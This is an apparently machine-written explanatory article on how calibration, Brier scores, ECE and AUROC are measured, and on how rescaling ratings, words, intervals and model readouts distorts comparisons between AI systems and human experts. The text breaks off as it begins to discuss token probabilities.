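# Comparing the calibration of AI systems and human experts when scores are rescaled

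## What calibration is and how forecasts are scored

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of those with a 70% forecast, and so on. Dawid defined calibration this way for weather forecasting in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), and the definition also applies to anyone or anything that puts numbers on uncertain claims, such as a doctor estimating a patient's risk, an entrant in a forecasting contest, or a language model asked how sure it is of its answer. Researchers now often compare the calibration of language models and people, and readers tend to take the result to mean simply that the AI is better or worse calibrated than the humans.

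Readers need to know what the researchers behind such a verdict measured, because quite often it wasn't calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Each answer came with a probability that it was right. The main measure was the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 0.103 and the volunteer 0.105, and the researchers interpret lower scores as better calibration. But they also report expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. The volunteer had the best ECE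 of all sixteen participants, at 0.053, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The model is slightly better calibrated than the human in one column and somewhat worse in the other. Neither gap deserves much weight, because the human was a single non-expert volunteer and the Brier difference of 0.002 is smaller than the model's own run-to-run variation of 0.006. The two columns can disagree because they measure different things.

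### Calibration and discrimination

Good calibration is easy to achieve. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, a daily forecast of 30% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Foster and Hart (2022) make the stronger claim that a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, and conclude that calibration is the wrong test for identifying expertise.

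The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give higher numbers to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it does not. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of tools for predicting surgical outcomes, explains that AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

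AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so halving every probability a doctor gives leaves it unchanged but may make the calibration much worse. Clinical researchers are familiar with this distinction. *Tutorial*, a guide to prediction research on blood clots, treats calibration, discrimination and overall performance as separate properties of a model.

### The Brier score and the log score

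Overall performance is where the Brier score belongs. For $n$ events with stated probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, coded 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, it is

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was trying to solve a problem of incentives. Under many ways of grading forecasts, a forecaster could do better by playing the system than by writing down what he believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove that temptation. (The original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern figure. This occasionally trips people who compare old scores with new ones.)

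The proof that it works takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. With probability $q$ the event occurs and the penalty is $(1-p)^2$; otherwise the penalty is $p^2$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=p^2-2pq+q=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so only reporting the honest belief gives the lowest expected penalty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

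Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The log score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is $\ln p$ if the event occurs and $\ln(1-p)$ if it does not, so higher (closer to zero) is better. The two rules differ in how they penalize extreme mistakes. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, the penalty on that question is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the log score.

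The leftover term $q(1-q)$ is the expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows the true probability. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance, so a perfect forecaster of coin tosses looks much worse than a perfect forecaster of rare diseases.

### Ten events, two forecasters

Take ten events, of which five occur. Forecaster A says 50% every time. Forecaster B says 90% for five of the events, of which four occur, and 10% for the other five, of which one occurs. (Nobody could tell an 80% rate from a 90% rate with five events. Let the ten stand for ten thousand in the same proportions.)

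A is perfectly calibrated, since half of the 50% events happened. Each forecast misses by 0.5, so A's Brier score is 0.25. B misses by 0.1 on eight events and by 0.9 on two, which gives

$$\frac{8\times 0.01+2\times 0.81}{10}=0.17$$

B is miscalibrated, though. Events it forecast at 90% happened 80% of the time, and events it forecast at 10% happened 20% of the time. The forecasts in each group are off by ten percentage points, so B's ECE is 0.10, compared with zero for A.

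B is more accurate than A but worse calibrated, and almost anyone would prefer B's forecasts. B has a better Brier score, a better log score (−0.54, compared with −0.69 for A) and a higher AUROC (0.8, compared with 0.5).

The same thing happens in less artificial cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal on whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and the 0.5% forecasts never do, so the informed forecaster is worse calibrated but has the lower Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

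### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how the pieces fit together in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by stated value. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts in group $k$, $P_k$ the probability stated there, $f_k$ the share of those events that occurred, and $\bar{o}$ the share of all events that occurred. Then the Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

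$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures calibration error, so despite its name, a smaller value is better. Resolution reflects discrimination and is large when the groups have very different event rates. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

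B's reliability term, which measures overconfidence here, is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution measures how well B tells the events apart. The event rates of 80% and 20% each lie 0.3 from the overall rate of 50%, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which gives B a score of 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. A's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so A's score is 0.25.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to read the terms. Replacing every forecast with the event rate of its group changes B's 90% to 80% and B's 10% to 20%, which lowers B's score from 0.17 to 0.16. Reliability is the size of that improvement (0.17 − 0.16). Resolution is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast at the overall event rate (0.25 − 0.16).

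An overall score therefore combines calibration with other components, and calibration is often the smallest. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of language models as risk estimators, decomposed the pooled scores of two frontier models predicting success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. Their Brier scores were about 0.129, which is 0.006 for reliability (the calibration term), minus 0.040 for resolution, plus 0.163 for uncertainty. If another forecaster scored 0.120 on the same tasks, the 0.009 gap could not come from calibration alone, because perfect calibration would have lowered the models' scores by only 0.006.

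Brier scores are often mistaken for measures of calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of prediction-market questions called KalshiBench, describes a Brier score of 0.20 as good calibration and 0.33 as poor. It also puts superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) at 0.15 to 0.20. Forecaster A's score of 0.25 falls between good and poor on that scale, even though Forecaster A has no calibration error.

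This mistake is common in medicine. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists it as one of five misconceptions and illustrates it with simulations. In one, the forecasts are for osteoporosis, which 7% of people in the data have, and each is ten percentage points above the true risk. Their median Brier score is 0.064. In another, the forecasts are for smoking, at 26%, and match the true risks exactly. Their median score is 0.168. The miscalibrated forecasts score much better because osteoporosis is rare. A second comparison uses the same population for both sets of forecasts, with true risks drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that are always ten points too high and forecasts that are randomly ten points too high or too low both have a median score of 0.176, although the first set overstates the average risk by almost ten points and the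 second gets it right.

The decomposition also helps with the puzzle in *ConfidenceBench*. The "event" there is that the respondent's own answer is correct, so each respondent faces a different set of outcomes and has a different uncertainty term. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, which makes the uncertainty 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208. The uncertainty is about 0.182 for Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 76.0% correctly, and about 0.143 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which answered 82.7% correctly. All three have Brier scores within 0.002 of each other, but the components of those scores differ. Subtracting each Brier score from its uncertainty gives resolution minus reliability, which is 0.103 for the volunteer, 0.079 for Claude and 0.040 for Gemini.

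Gemini and the volunteer had nearly equal Brier scores, but "human-level calibration" would be a poor description of this result. Gemini's score is due mostly to getting more answers right. The volunteer got fewer right, but was generally more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones. Gemini also had less room to show this, since a respondent who is nearly always right has few errors to flag.

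The Brier score is still a useful measure, and Foster and Hart recommend it for testing expertise because it covers more than calibration. The remedy for its limitations is to report its parts separately. Paleka and colleagues advise computing at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a Brier score, a calibration error and an AUROC.

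### Three operations that change a comparison

Researchers usually convert, normalize and correct the raw numbers from people and models before using them in these formulas. "Rescaling" can refer to three operations with quite different effects. Two of them change the forecasts, and the table shows both applied to B.

| Forecasts | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
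| A: always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: 90% and 10% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| B after report rescaling: 100% and 0% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| B after recalibration: 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.8 |

**Report rescaling** changes the confidence number that a person or model gave, before scoring. Suppose B had answered on a five-point scale, with 5 for the likely events and 1 for the unlikely ones. An analyst who stretches the scale so that 1 means 0% and 5 means 100% gets the third row. An analyst who uses the midpoints of five equal intervals gets 10% and 90%, as in the second row. This choice alone doubles B's calibration error, even though B's answers are the same. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of language models' self-assessments, stretches each model's ratings so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 before computing ECE, so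 the result depends on both the ratings and the stretching.

**Score rescaling** changes the accuracy score computed from the reported probabilities. It doesn't change the probabilities themselves, so calibration stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark comparing AI systems with human forecasters, now converts Brier scores into a "Brier Index" by taking the square root, subtracting it from one and multiplying by 100%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives an example in which the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6%. By the same formula, A gets 50% and B about 59%. Rescaling can change the apparent size of a gap between scores and, for some conversions, whether honest reporting is still the best strategy.

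**Recalibration** also changes the reports, but it uses outcomes to determine the change. In Dawid's simplest case, if it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, a user of the forecasts might read "30%" as 20%. Doing this to B produces the last row of the table, where the calibration error is gone and the resolution is still 0.09. More generally, Zhu and Ebert note in teaching material on forecast verification that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. The last row makes B look better than it should, because the correction was based on the outcomes of the same ten events used to score it. A fair test would apply a correction based on earlier forecasts to new ones.

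## Converting ratings, words and partial ranges into probabilities

Analysts rescale reports because many people don't give their answers as probabilities on a full 0% to 100% scale. A doctor might circle a number from 1 to 5, a witness might say "fairly sure", and a quiz-taker might pick a point between 50% and 100%. Analysts have to decide what probability each answer stands for before they can compare it with a model's percentages or compute a Brier score.

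### Rating scales

The usual method is linear. If $c$ is the rating and the scale runs from $l$ to $u$, the converted confidence is

$$\hat c=\frac{c-l}{u-l}$$

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) uses this formula to convert language models' answers on scales such as 0–5, 0–20 and 60–100 to a common range from 0 to 1. Nobody knows whether a doctor who circles 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 means 75%, so applying the formula to such ratings is not like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, where the relation between the two scales is known.

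Other conversions are about as defensible. An analyst can divide the rating by the highest possible rating, or split the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals and use their midpoints. Suppose the cases doctors rate 4 turn out to be positive 45% of the time.

| Convention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Overconfidence at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, endpoints at 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 30 points |
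| Rating divided by 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 35 points |
| Interval midpoints | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 25 points |

The doctors come out overconfident in every row, but the size of the error varies by ten points depending only on the convention. If 72% of the cases had proved positive, the doctors would come out overconfident by 3 or 8 points under the first two conventions and underconfident by 2 under the last. For comparison, the human volunteer and the best-calibrated model cited from *ConfidenceBench* differed by less than two points of ECE.

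More data would not settle which row is right, because the doctors stated only ratings and the analyst supplied the probabilities. The gap between probability and frequency therefore mixes the doctors' error with the analyst's. If 45% of the cases rated 4 prove positive, an analyst who reads "4" as 45% will find the doctors perfectly calibrated at that rating. An analyst who uses the linear formula instead assumes that the doctors mean 0% by the bottom of the scale, 100% by the top, and equal steps of probability in between, which is a large part of what a calibration study sets out to test. In *Confidence and Accuracy*, a master's thesis on ways of asking for confidence, Nemestothy (2024) makes the same criticism of agreement-style rating scales, which calibration researchers use widely.

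Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, asked 69 trainee general practitioners to diagnose 12 written cases and rate their confidence from 1 ("very, very little") to 9 ("very, very much"). Experienced doctors scored the accuracy of each diagnosis as 0, 0.5 or 1. To put confidence on the same scale, the researchers converted ratings of 1–3 to 0, 4–6 to 0.5 and 7–9 to 1, partly because people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. They then subtracted accuracy from confidence and found an average overconfidence of 0.18.

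The mean rating was 5.63 and the mean accuracy 0.42, which is enough to redo the sum. The linear formula gives an overconfidence of 0.16, dividing by nine gives 0.21, and interval midpoints give 0.15. So the finding that these residents were somewhat overconfident holds up under all of the conventions, mainly because their average rating was near the middle of the scale, where the conventions nearly agree. Individual ratings are less forgiving. A 7 counts as complete certainty under the researchers' recoding and as 75% under the linear formula, so residents who were right on three quarters of their 7s would be 25 points overconfident in one analysis and perfectly calibrated in the other. (Radiologists' suspicion categories raise the same difficulty.)

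### Two-choice questions

Many studies of human confidence use questions with two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. The respondent picks one and then gives a confidence between 50%, for a pure guess, and 100%. Researchers call this the half-range scale. These numbers are already probabilities and need no conversion, but an analyst who applies the linear formula out of habit, with $l=0.5$ and $u=1$, gets

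$$\hat c=\frac{c-0.5}{0.5}=2c-1$$

and a confidence of 75% becomes 0.50. If the respondent was well calibrated, 75% of those answers were right, and the analyst will now report 25 points of underconfidence. The error is largest for guesses, where 50% becomes 0, and disappears at 100%.

As derived in the previous section, the expected Brier penalty for reporting $p$ when the true probability is $q$ is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. If the original confidence was calibrated, any conversion therefore worsens the expected score by the average squared change in the probabilities. Moving 0.75 to 0.50 adds 0.0625 and raises the score from 0.1875 to 0.25, which the respondent would also have received by assigning 0.50 to every answer.

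The stretched number can be read as the share of questions a person knows the answer to. If a person knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, their accuracy is $k+(1-k)/2$, so $k$ is twice their accuracy minus one. An analyst may therefore stretch confidence this way if they also stretch accuracy, but doing so doubles every gap between the two. Someone with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy is 10 points overconfident before stretching and 20 points after (60% against 40%). If an analyst stretches both figures for only one side of a comparison, the difference between the sides is partly a result of the stretching.

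The chance of guessing correctly falls as the number of options rises, and on a four-choice question it is 25%. Dai and Wang told their models that the bottom of each scale meant "no confidence", and one of their three datasets consisted of four-choice questions. A model that followed the instruction literally and gave the bottom number whenever it guessed would have looked 25 points underconfident on those answers.

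On a full-range scale, which runs from 0% to 100%, researchers often fix the statement in advance ("Zambia has the larger population") and ask for the probability that it is true. Analysts can fold such answers onto the half-range scale by treating a 20% as a choice of the opposite answer with 80% confidence. Folding never changes the Brier score, because 20% is as far from "false" (0%) as 80% is from "right" (100%), but it can change calibration. For example, a forecaster might say 80% for events that happen 90% of the time and, equally often, 20% for events that happen 30% of the time. Both forecasts are ten points too low, and the ECE is 0.10. After folding, every forecast has 80% confidence, and the answers are right 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, which averages exactly 80%. The ECE falls to zero and no longer shows that the forecaster consistently underestimates the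 probability of events.

### Likelihoods that add up to more than one

A doctor may give three possible diagnoses likelihoods of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 1.3, so an analyst may divide each by the total to get 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

Dividing a doctor's estimates by their total is reasonable if exactly one of the diagnoses must be correct, because the probabilities must then add up to one, and people's estimates often add up to more. But there are other ways to correct the estimates. Dividing by the total shrinks every number by the same proportion, although the doctor may have been right about the leading diagnosis and careless about the others.

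When the diagnoses can occur together, their likelihoods need not add up to one. A patient can have heart failure, pneumonia and anemia at once. If a doctor's likelihoods of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for these are calibrated, dividing them by their sum of 1.3 makes them too low by 14, 9 and 7 points. When the list is incomplete, dividing makes the likelihoods too high. If a doctor gives three mutually exclusive diagnoses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and leaves 0.2 for anything else, dividing by 0.8 raises the first to 0.63 and removes that 0.2. Adding "none of these" as a fourth option before dividing prevents this.

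Dividing by the total also makes each number depend on the others in the list. If the doctor who gave the 0.6 had added another possibility at 0.2, the 0.6 would have become 0.40 instead of 0.46, though the doctor's opinion of the leading diagnosis would not have changed. Dividing can also reverse the order of two patients ranked by the number for their leading diagnosis. One patient's 0.6 out of a total of 1.3 becomes 0.46, while another's 0.5 out of a total of 1.0 stays at 0.50.

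### Why AUROC survives most conversions

Apart from such reversals, most conversions keep the order of the answers, and that is enough to protect AUROC. Let $S^+$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive case and $S^-$ that of a randomly chosen negative case. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUROC}=P(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12P(S^+=S^-)$$

Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to every score preserves the order or tie between every pair of cases, because $g(a)>g(b)$ exactly when $a>b$, and $g(a)=g(b)$ exactly when $a=b$. Both probabilities, and therefore AUROC, stay the same.

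Calibration has no such protection. Suppose the distinct scores are $s_1<\dots<s_K$ and the events at score $s_k$ occur with frequency $f_k$. Choose any increasing numbers $q_1<\dots<q_K$ between 0 and 1, and join the points $(s_k,q_k)$ with straight lines. The result is a strictly increasing function that turns each $s_k$ into $q_k$, and with one bin per score the calibration error becomes

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,|q_k-f_k|$$

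If the frequencies rise with the scores, setting $q_k=f_k$ makes the error zero. Setting all the $q_k$ just below 1 moves the error towards the share of events that did not occur, and changing the $q_k$ gradually from the first set of values to the second produces every error in between. For Forecaster B in the previous section, the two groups of events occurred 80% and 20% of the time. If an analyst converts B's forecasts of 90% and 10% to 51% and 50%, the ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.295. If the analyst converts them to 99% and 98%, it rises to 0.485. AUROC is 0.8 in all three cases.

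A researcher can compare the AUROC of doctors' ratings with that of a model's percentages without deciding what probability a 4 represents. If the ratings are converted, the conversion must be strictly increasing to guarantee that AUROC stays the same. Kuhn and colleagues' recoding merges 7, 8 and 9, so a correct diagnosis rated 9 and a wrong one rated 7, which the resident had ranked correctly, become tied. Dividing by a total that differs from patient to patient isn't a single function of the score, so it can raise or lower AUROC.

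The proof also assumes that the answers are collected first and changed afterwards. If the researchers had asked the question in another form, people might have given different answers, and those answers might have ranked in a different order.

### Half-range against full-range answers

Weber and Brewer (2003) studied face recognition in *The effect of judgment type and confidence scale on confidence-accuracy calibration*. People either judged single faces as old or new or picked the previously seen face from a pair, and gave their confidence on a half-range or a full-range scale. Calibration was better on the half-range scale. On the full-range scale, accuracy rose with confidence only between 50% and 100%.

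This is probably because people and analysts interpret the lower half of the scale differently. Someone who chooses between two answers and then reports 20% confidence may mean "I was more or less guessing", but the analyst scores it as a prediction that the answer has an 80% chance of being wrong. If so, the half-range scale removes an answer that people misuse without improving their self-knowledge. The type of judgment also mattered. Participants who chose between pairs of faces were markedly underconfident, while those who judged single faces were well calibrated.

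Nemestothy tested the two scales on general-knowledge questions with 232 participants, recruited through an online work platform and a personal network, and found better Brier scores with the half-range scale. The thesis also reviews earlier studies that disagree, and counts Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, among those that favored the full range. Ronis and Yates compared three ways of asking for probabilities about basketball games and general knowledge. One of them included an irrelevant cue, which raised people's confidence and overconfidence and hurt their calibration. That result is stronger evidence that small features of the question matter than that either scale is better.

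Some of the difference may not come from judgment. *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment* (Juslin, Olsson and Björkman, 1997) shows that if people make random errors when they turn a feeling into a number, full-range answers should look more overconfident than half-range answers.

For example, suppose someone privately believes option A is 60% likely, that belief is perfectly calibrated, and they misreport it by 20 points in either direction equally often. On the full range, they write 80% or 40%. After folding, the 80% is a choice of A that is right 60% of the time, and the 40% becomes a choice of B, with 60% confidence, that is right 40% of the time. Average confidence is 70% and average accuracy is 50%, so the person appears overconfident by 20 points. On the half range, they have already chosen A, so the error can't reverse the choice, and they can't report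 less than 50%. Their answers are 80% and 50%, which average 65%. Accuracy is 60%, so the overconfidence is only 5 points.

The ends of the half-range scale also create a bias, which Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) call a scale-end effect in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. A person who is guessing can only err upwards from 50%, and one who is certain can only err downwards from 100%. Suppose a person guesses on 100 questions and knows the answers to another 100, but mistakenly reports 75% confidence on a fifth of each set. Their average confidence is 55% on the guesses, where accuracy is 50%, and 95% on the known answers, where accuracy is 100%. These errors alone make the person appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Juslin and colleagues fitted an error model to almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory and closely reproduced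 the calibration curve.

Their argument weakens a lot of older evidence for human overconfidence on general-knowledge questions. The half-range scale still produces at least this artifact.

### Intervals against probabilities

The effects are much larger when people have to produce a range. A researcher can ask for the probability that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, or for the smallest interval that the respondent is 90% sure contains Burma's population. Both answers depend on the same belief, so a coherent respondent should be equally well calibrated in both.

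*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) summarizes work comparing people's probability judgments with their intervals, including a 1999 study by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson. People's probabilities are often fairly realistic, but their intervals are far too narrow. When people give intervals that they are 100% sure of, only about 40% of the true values typically fall inside. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants set limits meant to catch 90% of true values, but average hit rates were between about 30% and 35%.

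Hansson and colleagues point out that those earlier comparisons were flawed because the probability questions concerned one side of the distribution (is the population above 75 million?) while the intervals concerned both. They therefore had 20 students produce intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Another 20 students saw those same intervals and gave the probability that each contained the true figure. The students who judged intervals were overconfident by about 10 points, and those who produced them by significantly more. When the judges then produced their own intervals, they became as overconfident as the first 20 students.

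Hansson and colleagues explain this by the small samples people draw from memory, without assuming that people are vain or biased. A person asked about Burma's population recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries and treats them as representative. To judge how likely a given interval is to contain the true value, the person uses the share of recalled values inside it, which is noisy but roughly right on average. To produce a 100% interval, the person takes the lowest and highest recalled values as its ends. If the person recalls three countries, Burma's population is a fourth value from the same set and is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth, so it falls outside the interval half of the time. Hansson and colleagues' simulation gave the same result for samples of three. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a later model of how people form judgments by mental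 sampling, also attributes narrow intervals to narrow samples.

Critics can object that the two formats need different measures, because intervals yield a single hit rate at a level the researcher chose, whereas respondents choose their own numbers in probability judgments. *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* raises this problem and addresses it by having the same people use both methods on the same stocks. Hansson and colleagues gave both groups identical intervals and subtracted hit rate from confidence in each. But their measure is a difference between averages, so students who gave a middling probability to every interval could have done well on it while knowing little about any country.

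It is also unclear how much overconfidence remains when people judge intervals instead of producing them. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments in which judging intervals almost eliminated the overconfidence that came from producing them, whereas Hansson and colleagues' students kept about 10 points of it. Either way, the effect of the format is large enough to obscure the real difference in most comparisons between people and AI. If a researcher asks experts for 90% intervals and a model for probabilities, the format alone may make the experts appear tens of points worse calibrated, a gap that would largely disappear if they answered the model's question.

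### Words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their written advice to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", and Kennedy took the odds to be favorable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the episode. The invasion failed, so the forecast's Brier penalty is 0.09 if an analyst converts "a fair chance" to the 30% its writers meant, and 0.36 if the analyst converts it to the 60% a reader might infer.

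Converting words into probabilities is difficult even when the words have official definitions, because readers don't follow those definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities above 66%. A lexicon that researchers built from US readers' own interpretations would define it as 40% to 75%. An analyst who converts "likely" to the midpoint of the range gets 83% under the official definition and about 58% under the readers' one. If the events happen 70% of the time, the experts who called them likely are overconfident by 13 points under the first conversion and underconfident by 12 under the second.

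Converting a probability word to a single number also loses information. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* describes probability words as conveying a rough location, a degree of imprecision, and different weights for different values within the range. Someone who says "likely" may be declining to choose a value between 60% and 80%, so converting the word to 70% could attribute to them a choice they didn't make.

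Words can still be useful measures of confidence. In *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, 634 participants each attempted 16 lineup identifications and stated their confidence on a numeric scale, on a verbal scale or in their own words. The words were about as informative about accuracy as the numbers. *The relationship between confidence and accuracy* (2018) compared purely verbal scales with scales that combined words and numbers, and found that the type of scale made no difference at the highest level of confidence. Both results concern how well confidence separates right identifications from wrong ones. A police officer can count how often "highly confident" witnesses are right without assigning a percentage to the phrase, but would need one to call the witnesses overconfident.

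Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost when numerical probabilities are converted into words. They used 888,328 forecasts on 380 geopolitical questions from 1,832 participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the verbal category it fell in and recomputed the Brier scores.

| Categories | All forecasters, mean increase in Brier score | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
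|---|---|---|---|
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three bins (low, medium, high) | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two bins | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Coarse categories hurt the best forecasters most, but the enormous percentage increases in superforecasters' Brier scores partly reflect how small those scores were to begin with. A 99% forecast of something that happens has a Brier penalty of 0.0001. Rounding it to 83.3%, the midpoint of the top third, raises the penalty to 0.028, an increase of almost 28,000% but less than 0.03 in absolute terms. Averages of such percentages are a poor guide to absolute accuracy, and the medians are safer.

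Nobody in the tournament answered in words. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the project did not randomly assign people to different response scales, so their figures show what is lost in conversion but not how people would have answered if they could only use words. For forecasters other than the superforecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts into seven bins slightly improved the median score. Moving an overconfident 99% down to 93%, the middle of its bin, crudely corrects for overconfidence. A conversion can therefore make people look better calibrated than they are, as well as worse.

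### Rounding, wording and rewards

People given a full percentage scale mostly choose round numbers. In the tournament data, 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and a further 25% were other multiples of five. If people used every whole percentage equally, only about 21% would be multiples of five. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, finds clear rounding in US professional forecasters' probabilities of an economic decline, although they round their point forecasts of inflation and unemployment only modestly. Language models favor round numbers too, according to Dai and Wang.

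Forecasters who round may still be able to tell 62% from 65%, and rounding usually has little effect on their calibration. If calibrated forecasts are spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest ten points moves each by at most five and adds an average of $0.1^2/12$, or about 0.0008, to the Brier score. Superforecasters lost accuracy in every part of the scale when Friedman and colleagues rounded their forecasts into seven bins, so their finer distinctions held information. Rounding matters more near the ends of the scale, because the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong. About 19% of the tournament forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Someone who believed 2% but wrote 0% for neatness would risk that penalty, though the rounding would barely change their Brier score.

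The wording of a question can change people's answers even when the scale is still 0 to 100. In *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy*, college students answered 40 two-choice questions. Some then gave the probability that they had chosen correctly, while others said how many out of 100 questions they would get right if they felt equally certain about all of them. The second wording produced lower numbers and fewer claims of complete certainty. Lower confidence improves calibration for overconfident people but worsens it for others, so which wording looks better will depend on how hard the questions are.

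Researchers sometimes infer confidence from the bets people will take instead of asking them for a number. Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2014), in *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, compared unpaid self-reports with a method that finds the sure payment a person values as highly as a bet on their own performance. The self-reports varied with difficulty, as many earlier studies had found, whereas people generally looked underconfident under the betting method.

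Betting money may make people more careful, but this method also requires converting dollar amounts into probabilities. If a bet pays $10 for a right answer, someone who is 70% sure and dislikes risk might accept a guaranteed $6 instead. An analyst who divides 6 by 10 would record a confidence of 60%, making a well-calibrated person appear ten points underconfident.

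## How prompts and readout methods change a model's stated confidence

Researchers can measure a person's confidence only by asking for a number, a word or a bet. With a language model, they can also read the probabilities it uses to generate text, or ask the same question many times and see how often the answer changes. These methods often give very different numbers for the same answer, so whether a model appears better calibrated than a group of doctors can depend on the method used.

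### Written numbers, token probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for a number, which researchers call verbalized confidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that describes a patient and asks how likely a clinical outcome is, with the answer given as numbers between 0 and 1 for "No" and "Yes". A second version of the prompt adds that the answer will be scored with a squared-error rule.

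Token probability needs no such question. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If an answer has $T$ tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the $p_t$. Long answers get very small products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead:

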